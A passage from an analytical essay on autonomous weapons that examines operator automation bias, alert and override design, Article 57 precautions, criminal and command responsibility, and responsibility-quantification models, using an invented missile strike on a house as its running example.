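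Operators may also defer to a machine because their commanders order them to. Israel has used software called Lavender to search for suspected fighters in Gaza. According to early reports, operators had only seconds to approve each target. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and attribute the way Israel used the system to the confidence levels that its commanders had accepted. If a commander tells operators to act on every match above a certain score, an operator who does so may have no automation bias. Testing individual operators would not reveal the problem, and redesigning their screens would not fix it.

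### Getting a second judgement

Schwarz concedes that training and experience might help, but she doubts that operators can understand an AI system well enough to cope when it fails. Interface designers are more hopeful, and some of their proposals have now been partly tested.

One option is to show the operator the evidence behind the machine's answer. In the Israeli study, giving participants more detailed information closed the gap between their responses to human and AI intelligence, and according to the abstract, explanatory features made people evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. When the machine prompts the operator to fire, closing that gap means approving more of its strikes, which is an improvement only if the machine is right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that explanations that are too simple or demand too much of the reader can increase misplaced trust.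 The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* raises concerns about a promise by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that new systems will explain their own reasoning, because such promises suggest that people will need to exercise less judgement. A picture of the doorway is safer in this respect than a written explanation, since the operator can look at it and disagree.

The effect of displaying the machine's confidence has been tested less directly. In the aircraft experiments, researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. The West Point cadets switched nearly twice as often for the well-tested advisers, whether human or AI. That was sensible, but the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so an adviser's description was no guide to whether its advice was correct. A score from tests at sea could similarly mislead operators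 in a town. The Australian researchers recommend testing displays that show the software's confidence for each object.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the AI's answer, or showing the answer only on request. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overtrust. But participants in their own study chose an answer before the robot gave its answer, and most still changed theirs when the robot disagreed. The aircraft experiments used the same order, and people mostly kept their answers. Judging first may help, but it evidently isn't enough when the person is unsure and cannot check. Showing advice only on request would suit software that recommends targets, but it wouldn't help the child, because an operator watching the vehicles has no reason to ask about the door.

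The evidence on training operators with machine errors is mixed. The Australian researchers recommend it, and cadets who have learned about AI's failings may be less easily misled. But one visible mistake made many of the Australian cadets distrust correct labels too. On the other hand, Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when the machine has been consistently accurate. Exercises should therefore include misses and false alarms at roughly the rates operators will meet in the field, and operators should learn afterwards which alarms were right. Nobody told the participants in the drone simulation, so they could not learn that the robot was choosing at random.

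### Alerts, refusals and overrides

The earlier figures for 1,000 strikes show how much depends on the operator's reaction. Suppose that only the operator can stop an attack, that the operator now sees every alarm, and that some share of the alarms changes the mind of an operator who had seen nobody.

| Share of contradicting alarms the operator accepts | Strikes that hit civilians | Aborted strikes |
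|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 68 |
| 20% | 25 | 91 |
| 60% | 14 | 138 |
| All | 3 | 185 |

The same detector and screen could thus prevent 5 strikes on civilians or 27, depending on how often operators accept the alarms. These rows assume that operators accept true and false alarms equally often. If operators could tell them apart well enough to accept 80 per cent of the true alarms and 20 per cent of the false ones, about 8 strikes would hit civilians and the army would abort about 107. Both figures are better than those in the 60 per cent row, and the improvement comes from the operators' independent judgement. The studies give no reason to assume that operators will distinguish true alarms from false ones this well merely because they have received the alert.

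The operator's psychology matters only if there is time to overrule a refusal. Otherwise, the result is the bottom row. The drone simulation suggests that people who meant to attack will often give way when a machine reports civilians, so operators might let mistaken refusals stand even when a patrol is in danger. The Australian cadets' loss of trust suggests the opposite risk, that after a few aborts over dogs, operators might start overriding refusals out of habit. The slow procedure that Arkin and colleagues propose for forcing an attack would restrain that habit, but it would also make mistaken refusals harder to correct.

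Recording overrides may also discourage operators from making them. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people defer to a machine partly so that they can share the blame if things go wrong. An operator who overrides the machine gives up that protection. If the log records only overrides, investigators will focus on disagreements and miss the times operators accepted the machine's judgment without thinking. None of the experiments tested whether people decide differently when they know that investigators will read the record.

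To show whether the operator formed a separate view, a log must record that view before the alert appears. In the drone simulation, students who kept their answer after the robot agreed became 16 points more confident, although its agreement was random. A confidence rating taken afterwards would therefore partly measure the robot's influence. With a circling drone, the operator could enter what is in the doorway before the screen shows the software's label. A superior who has to confirm an override could answer the same question before seeing the operator's answer or the label. When the missile is six seconds from the house, there is no time to ask, and delaying the alert to get a cleaner record would put the child at greater risk.

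## Whose knowledge counts in law, and who is held responsible

If the missile hits the house and the child dies, investigators will ask who knew the child was there. The missile's memory held an image six seconds before impact. The operator may or may not have received it, and the commander was in another building. The law of armed conflict places its duties on states and people, so the image matters legally only if somebody had a duty to look at it, pass it on, or build a weapon that would react to it.

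### What Article 57 requires

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) sets a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians. People who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm. A separate paragraph requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended "if it becomes apparent" later that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.

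"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, interpret this to mean that an attacker must accept extra risk to spare civilians only if a reasonable attacker in the same position would do so.

The house contains a command post, which is a lawful target, and the child in the doorway is a bystander, so the duty to cancel the attack arises only if the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military advantage. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that destroying a command facility is worth more early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat, so five civilian deaths might be proportionate early on and excessive later. Suppose from here on that most of the staff have moved out. The house is still worth hitting if no civilians are present, but a child's death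 would be clearly excessive, and both the commander and the operator know this.

If the figure at the door is a friendly soldier, Article 57 does not cover them, because it protects civilians. The soldier's protection comes from the rules of engagement and the army's military law, under which a court martial can punish carelessness.

The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey have not joined the 1977 treaty, but customary law still binds them. Customary law consists of rules that states follow because they regard them as obligatory. Schmitt and Thurnher consider Article 57 part of customary law. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law also lists the duty to cancel, which it places on "each party to the conflict" and limits to what is feasible.

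### When something "becomes apparent"

Article 57 of the treaty doesn't specify to whom the facts must become apparent. On one reading, only the knowledge of the people conducting the attack counts. If the operator's screen showed only two parked vehicles and a closed door, the duty to cancel never arose. This reading fits the ordinary meaning of "apparent" and is fair to the operator, who cannot act on an image they never received. Criminal courts also consider what an accused person actually knew, but they do so to decide on punishment, which doesn't settle what Article 57 requires. The drawback of this reading is that an army could reduce its duties by keeping the software's detections off the screen.

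Under a reasonable-attacker reading, a fact counts as apparent if a sensible person using the same equipment would have recognized it. Schmitt and Thurnher propose a similar test, but for doubt about whether a target is lawful, not for the duty to cancel an attack. They imagine giving a reasonable human attacker all the information available to the weapon, and ask whether that person would attack. In the case of the house, a reasonable person with the missile's image would turn the missile away, so under this test the child's presence had become apparent even if the operator saw nothing.

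The British military manual, which they quote, sets a slightly more lenient standard for attackers, based on the information "reasonably available to them" at the time. The image was available aboard the missile at six seconds and to the operator at four and a half, or never if the enemy was jamming the link. How the standard applies therefore depends largely on whether "them" means only the people or also includes their equipment.

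The broadest reading counts everything that the attacking force possesses, including its sensor data. The wording gives this some support, because the paragraph on cancellation names no one, whereas the duty to verify falls on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack. The customary version supports it more strongly, because it places the duty on each party to the conflict. This reading would also cover the 2010 attack in Uruzgan, where analysts had reported children but the troops responsible for the decision were never told. Still, a fact has hardly become apparent if its only trace is a confidence score of 0.6 in a missile with six seconds left to fly. Taken literally, the reading would make an army responsible for every unread file. Limiting the duty to what is feasible removes most of that difficulty, since an army is not at fault for data it had no practicable way to use.

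The reasonable-attacker reading seems best for judging a person, as long as a court asks what that person could have seen. For judging a state, the case for counting the whole force's information is stronger, because the state chose the sensor, the radio link and the confidence threshold.

The treaty also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is enough doubt about their status to make a reasonable attacker hesitate. Schmitt and Thurnher apply this rule to bystanders as well as targets, and suggest that software could use size to flag a possible child. The rule would help when the software reports a child and the operator sees a crouching soldier. It would not help if the operator instead sees a dog, because it covers only the status of people.

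### Whether an army must use what its sensors detect

According to Schmitt and Thurnher, verifying a target requires "full use" of any sensors, on the weapon or elsewhere, that would make identification more reliable. An army that can spare a drone must not send a missile alone if sending the drone ahead would measurably improve identification. It may hold the drone back if the enemy would probably shoot it down or if the drone would save more civilians elsewhere. So if a missile can detect people, its users need a good reason to ignore the detections. They don't always have to show them to an operator, because an automatic abort also makes use of the sensor.

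Article 57 also affects the choice of weapon. Schmitt and Thurnher conclude that an army may not use an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would do the job as well with less harm to civilians and no significant extra risk to its operator. The same rule can favour autonomy, since a commander who has both the missile and an ordinary shell must choose the missile if it would destroy the house equally well and endanger fewer people. This partly answers the worry that strict rules would drive armies towards weapons that detect nothing, but only where the army already has the better weapon.

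A ministry that never bought the better weapon is harder to hold responsible. Margulies, in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, argues that the duty of "constant" care applies at every level of a state, including procurement, logistics and training. He gives the example of a planner who has only low-resolution video because the army manages its supplies badly. The planner has broken a rule only if a reasonable commander would find the video too vague to distinguish fighters from civilians. The planner also cannot reform the supply chain while planning an attack. Margulies would hold the state to its own duty to prevent such shortages.

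He acknowledges that most analysts apply constant care only to individual attacks. He also calls the state's duty relaxed, because it requires good faith and varies with a country's resources. An army would probably breach this duty if it removed child detection from its missiles to avoid the legal consequences of a detection, but might not if it could not afford the feature. Grimal and Pollard would demand more, since they expect the duty of precaution to make checking software compulsory.

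### Mistakes and guilty knowledge

A breach of Article 57 violates the law of armed conflict, but a war crime also requires a guilty mind. The required mental state is disputed, and Hathaway and Khan trace the dispute through several courts.

The International Criminal Court applies the strictest test. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, generally requires intent and knowledge, which means the accused must have meant to cause a result or been aware that it would follow "in the ordinary course of events". An honest mistake about the facts is therefore a defence if it removes that knowledge, even when the mistake was unreasonable. The crime closest to the strike on the house is intentionally launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. An operator who only lets a missile continue has not launched an attack, so a prosecutor would have to argue that failing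 to stop it is enough.

Other courts have accepted recklessness, which means recognising a serious risk and going ahead anyway. The ICRC describes a reckless person as someone who, "without being certain of a particular result, accepts the possibility of it happening". The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted this standard for attacks on civilians in its *Galić* judgment, but held that negligence was not enough. Hathaway and Khan argue that the Rome Statute's stricter test suits a court reserved for the gravest crimes and does not limit national courts. Some scholars disagree and treat the stricter test as the general rule.

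The argument for accepting recklessness is weaker when the victims are bystanders than when the attacker aimed at them. The 1977 treaty's definition of a grave breach through excessive civilian harm refers to knowledge, but a report to the Yugoslav tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign accepted recklessness for disproportionate attacks too. The legal scholar Jens Ohlin objects that attackers often know a lawful strike will kill some civilians, so if recklessness counted as intent, every such strike would look like a deliberate attack on civilians. He would prefer states to create a separate crime of recklessly attacking civilians. Hathaway and Khan reply that harm to bystanders is a separate issue.

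The choice of standard would matter a great deal in the invented case where the detector raises an alarm, the operator sees nobody and the chance that civilians are present is 23 per cent. An operator who attacks despite that risk does not know that a civilian will die, and so would probably not be guilty under the Rome Statute. A court that applied recklessness would ask whether the risk was justified. It might convict an operator whose drone could have circled for another look, but acquit one who was trying to save a trapped patrol.

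Marko Milanovic, another legal scholar whose work Hathaway and Khan discuss, divides honest mistakes into reasonable and unreasonable ones. A reasonable mistake breaks no rule if the attackers took every feasible precaution, although states often pay compensation without admitting liability. An unreasonable mistake violates the law of armed conflict because the attackers omitted a precaution they could have taken. It may still not be a crime, because Milanovic's test is close to negligence. The test depends on what attackers should have realised, whereas recklessness requires that they knew of a risk and disregarded it.

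Two NATO attacks in 1999 illustrate the difference. An American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because its crew was using an outdated map. Milanovic considers that mistake honest but probably unreasonable, because NATO could easily have checked. In the other attack, a pilot released a guided bomb at a railway bridge without knowing that a train was about to cross, and the bomb hit the train. He saw that the bridge was still standing and released a second bomb, which also hit the train. Ten people died. By the time he released the second bomb, the pilot had information that he had lacked the first time, much like an operator who receives an alert after launch. The committee that reviewed the attack for the prosecutor was divided over whether he was reckless in releasing the second bomb, but agreed not to recommend an investigation.

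Prosecutions for such mistakes are rare. After the attack on the Kunduz hospital killed 42 people, the US military disciplined sixteen service members but charged none, reasoning that nobody involved had known the building was a hospital. Hathaway and Khan know of no American service member convicted for a mistaken strike like those they studied in Iraq and Syria.

### Three versions of the strike

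Under the Rome Statute, commanders are liable if they knew or "should have known" that their forces were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This is close to a negligence standard, so prosecutors need not prove actual knowledge. But it applies only when a subordinate commits a crime, which software cannot do. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons obscure command responsibility by dividing the decision among machine, developers and operators. A more basic obstacle is that there may be no crime when the operator is innocent. Commanders remain liable for their own orders. For that liability, the Yugoslav tribunal's *Blaškić* judgment required the commander to be aware of a substantial likelihood that someone would commit a crime in carrying out the order.

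A state can be responsible without having a guilty mind. If its forces break the law of armed conflict, the state owes reparation, which can include compensation and an acknowledgement of the wrong. It must also investigate, and prosecute if the evidence supports it.

Suppose first that **the operator was never told**, because the designers did not build the missile to send its detections. The operator's mistake is honest, and it is reasonable because the screen showed an empty doorway. The operator acted with neither knowledge nor recklessness, so the commander has no subordinate's crime to answer for. The commander's own decision to launch is judged separately. Schmitt and Thurnher would ask how quickly conditions in the area were changing, how many of the relevant facts the weapon could evaluate, and how long ago anyone had last adjusted its settings. The longer that interval, the harder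 the launch is to defend. A commander might be reckless to send the missile into a busy street, knowing it would ignore people it detected, but probably not to send it into an evacuated district at night.

Whether the state breached its duty to cancel the attack depends on how "apparent" is read. If only the operator's knowledge counts, the duty never arose, although the state may still have failed to verify the target properly. If the missile's data count, the state breached the duty as long as stopping the attack was feasible. Stopping the attack was feasible in the example because suitable software could have turned the missile 360 metres off course.

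In another version, **the operator was told and let the attack continue**. An operator who honestly mistook the child for a dog lacked knowledge. Whether the mistake was reasonable depends on the picture and the time available. It would be much easier to excuse if the operator had a blurred figure and one second to decide than if they had a clear image from a circling drone. Alex Whiting, whom Hathaway and Khan cite, describes the typical reckless attacker as a commander who had time to reflect and was indifferent to whether the targets were civilian. An operator who recognised the child and carried on had knowledge even by the Rome Statute's standard, subject to the difficulty over "launching". If that was a crime, the commander may also be guilty, for instance if they did nothing after earlier records showed operators dismissing alerts without looking. The state is responsible unless the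 operator's mistake was reasonable.

The case is hardest for criminal law when the operator had switched the alerts off. The operator did not know about this child, but had chosen not to receive the information. A prosecutor using the Rome Statute would have to argue that deliberate ignorance amounts to knowledge. Recklessness fits better, because an operator who switches off warnings about civilians usually accepts that some of them would have been right.

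Most of the alarms in the earlier calculation were false (95 of 140). An operator who silences such alarms to concentrate on an urgent attack is less culpable than one who does so to avoid learning of a reason to stop. Even so, if attackers must make full use of their sensors, a mistake that results from silencing alarms will seldom be reasonable. A commander who ordered the alarms turned off could be directly liable. One who merely tolerated the practice might escape liability at the International Criminal Court, because the "should have known" rule requires a subordinate's crime, and the operator's conduct may not meet the Rome Statute's definition of one.

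| | Never told | Told, let it continue | Alerts switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator: knowledge | No | Only if they recognised the child | Doubtful |
| Operator: recklessness | No | If they saw a serious risk and had no good reason to take it | Likely, if they understood the risk |
| Commander: "should have known" | No subordinate's crime | Possible, if the operator committed a crime | Possible, if the operator committed a crime |
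| State | Responsible if stopping was feasible and the missile's data count | Responsible unless the mistake was reasonable | Responsible in most cases |

National courts may go further. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men of murder over Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a missile destroyed over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. The court accepted that the missile crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, but held that they had intended to shoot down an aircraft and kill its occupants. Soldiers in a regular army are normally immune from murder charges for lawful acts of war, so the case offers only limited guidance on the missile operator's responsibility. But Human Rights Watch's John Sifton has pointed to prosecutions for recklessness or negligence under American military law.

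### A person's share in the outcome

Courts ask whether somebody is guilty, but engineers have tried to measure how much a person contributed. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define the person's causal share as the part of the outcome that the machine's report leaves undetermined. For a weapon whose operator makes the final choice, the formula is

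Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

Z is the action, either continue or abort, and Y is the weapon's report. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. H(Z) is 0 if the action is always the same and 1 if both actions are equally likely. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once we know the report.

As an invented example, suppose the weapon reports a child in half of all attacks, and the operator is equally likely to follow the report whether or not it mentions a child. The operator then aborts half the time, so H(Z) is 1 bit. If the operator follows nine reports in ten, the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The operator's share is therefore about 47 per cent.

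| How often the operator follows the report | Operator's causal share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 75% | 81% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 99% | 8% |

As the weapon's information improves, a sensible operator has fewer reasons to depart from it, and the operator's share falls. In Douer and Meyer's weapon example, it dropped below 20 per cent once the weapon was more than twice as good as the operator at distinguishing targets from other objects. When the two were equally good, the operator's share was 40 to 60 per cent if both were accurate and 60 to 80 per cent if both were poor. The model gives the same share whether an attack needs the operator's approval or goes ahead unless the operator stops it. Douer and Meyer conclude that it can be misleading to treat a human in the loop as a guarantee of control.

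The model assumes that the person and the machine draw on independent information, that the person knows how reliable the machine is and weighs its reports rationally, and that time does not matter. None of these assumptions is safe six seconds before impact. The top row of the table also shows why nobody should use the share to measure merit or blame. An operator who tosses a coin has a share of 100 per cent, while one who checks every alert carefully and always agrees with it has a share of zero.

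The formula describes an average over many attacks, so it does not apply to a single death. For single events, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) uses two other metrics. One compares the best estimate from all the evidence with the estimates the person and the machine would each have reached alone. The other measures how reasonable the person's choice was.

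In Douer and Meyer's worked example, a system warns of a danger. The chance of danger is 72 per cent based on the warning alone, 1 per cent based only on what the person has seen, and 8 per cent based on both. The person dismisses the warning and turns out to be wrong. Because the combined estimate is much closer to the person's than to the machine's, Douer and Meyer put the human share of the information at 79 per cent. They also find the decision entirely reasonable. An operator who had strong evidence of a dog could likewise have contributed most to the fatal judgement without deserving blame for it.

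That verdict depends on the points the example assigns to each outcome. A missed danger loses 20 points, a false alarm loses 10, and a correct decision earns 10. Ignoring the warning has an expected value of 7.6, against −8.4 for heeding it. If a missed danger lost more than 220 points, heeding the warning would be the better choice on the same evidence. When the danger is the death of a child, somebody has to choose how many points a miss loses, and an investigator who uses the measure should ask who chose that number.

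### Scapegoats and shared responsibility

Douer and Meyer worry that an operator may carry full legal responsibility for an outcome they did very little to cause. They cite the idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which an operator's career can be sacrificed to protect the people who designed and bought a failed system, much as the front of a car crumples to protect its passengers. They warn that operators may face unjustified legal liability and blame themselves. An alert that arrived too late to act on could have these effects.

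The opposite worry is that nobody will be responsible. Wood (2024) argues in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* that in almost every case one or more people are plainly responsible for deploying the weapon and for what follows. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) attributes any gap in responsibility to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice", not to the technology. The British government, in a submission reproduced in Principles into Practice's *What is meant by "an accountability gap"?*, holds that existing law applies to autonomy in weapons without a gap. Even if that is so, a law can apply fully to a strike and still leave nobody a court could convict, for example when the operator was never told of the risk to civilians.

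Chomanski's *A Moral Bind?* (2023) discusses one proposed remedy, Taddeo and Blanchard's suggestion that armies should use autonomous weapons only if someone volunteers in advance to accept responsibility for certain actions by the weapons. That person could easily become a scapegoat. The arrangement would be fairer if the volunteer also had the power to change the confidence threshold or refuse the mission.

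Miller (2025) starts from how military units already work. In his example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb. A drone sends video, analysts confirm what the man is doing, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. Miller regards the killing as a joint action, for which each of them is morally responsible together with the others. He does not hold the weapon responsible, because it has no intentions and cannot act for moral reasons. He also assigns some responsibility to designers and manufacturers who knew a weapon was unpredictable.

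This differs from Douer and Meyer's model, in which the human share shrinks as the machine's contribution grows. On Miller's account, moral responsibility never passes to the machine, so if the operator has less of it, investigators should look for other people who have more. In the strike on the house, they might be the engineer who set the threshold at 0.8, the officer who gave one operator ten munitions to watch, and the commander who authorised the search.

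In Miller's account, a joint action requires people to pursue a shared end and to know that the others share it. This describes a drone crew well, but it less clearly describes an engineer who chose a threshold years earlier with no particular war in mind. The army may also discipline nobody if everybody shares responsibility. To address this, Miller proposes redesigning institutional roles so that particular people have particular duties beforehand. An army could make one officer answerable for thresholds and another for the number of alerts per operator, and judge operators only on what they could do in the time they had. This would make scapegoating harder and give a disciplinary inquiry somebody other than the operator to question, though it would not make a careless setting a war crime.

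Hathaway, who wrote the reform proposals in *"Mistakes" in War* without Khan, likewise doubts that wider criminal liability would prevent repeated mistakes. She thinks it would be more effective to insist that states correct the systems that produce them.

### What a log can prove

A good log would let investigators determine which version of the strike took place, including whether the operator never received the image or had it for three seconds. It should record when the camera detected the child, the software's confidence score and the threshold in force, when the missile sent the image, and when the screen displayed it. It should also record who switched the alerts off and when, and every command the operator gave.

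It would still be unclear whether the operator looked at the picture on the screen. The picture is evidence that the operator could have known, which is not enough under the Rome Statute. If the operator pressed a button marked "dog", that is some evidence that they honestly believed the picture showed a dog, though an operator who expects an inquiry has a reason to press it whatever they believe.

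Logs from many attacks can provide evidence that a single log cannot. If operators had switched off the alerts in forty of the last fifty missions, a commander with access to the records should have known about it. The same records would show how many alerts were false, which might support an operator's claim that ignoring them was reasonable. They would also supply some of the error rates needed for Douer and Meyer's single-event measures, but not the value to assign to failing to detect a child.

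During a battle at Baghuz in Syria in 2019, an American ground commander approved air strikes after receiving mistaken confirmation that no civilians were in the area. Afterwards an analyst asked on a secure chat who had dropped the bomb, and another replied, "We just dropped on 50 women and children." The message is strong evidence of what somebody could see after the bomb fell, but it does not show whether anyone had seen the women and children beforehand, which a court would need to know.

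The unit that ordered the Baghuz strike also made the first assessment of the casualties. Hathaway and Khan list such self-investigation, along with incomplete or inaccurate strike logs, among the faults in the American system. An army that expects its sensor data to be used as evidence against it has a reason to store less of it, so units should not be left to decide whether to keep a log. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons required interfaces to give operators "traceable feedback on system status", but an interface can show that a missile's camera is working without showing what the camera has detected.

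The evidence is also most likely to be lost when the operator has the best excuse. If the enemy was jamming the link, nobody received the image of the child before the missile exploded, so investigators won't have it either. The operator's console can record when the link failed, which would support the claim that no picture arrived, but it could not show whether the missile had detected the child and flown on.
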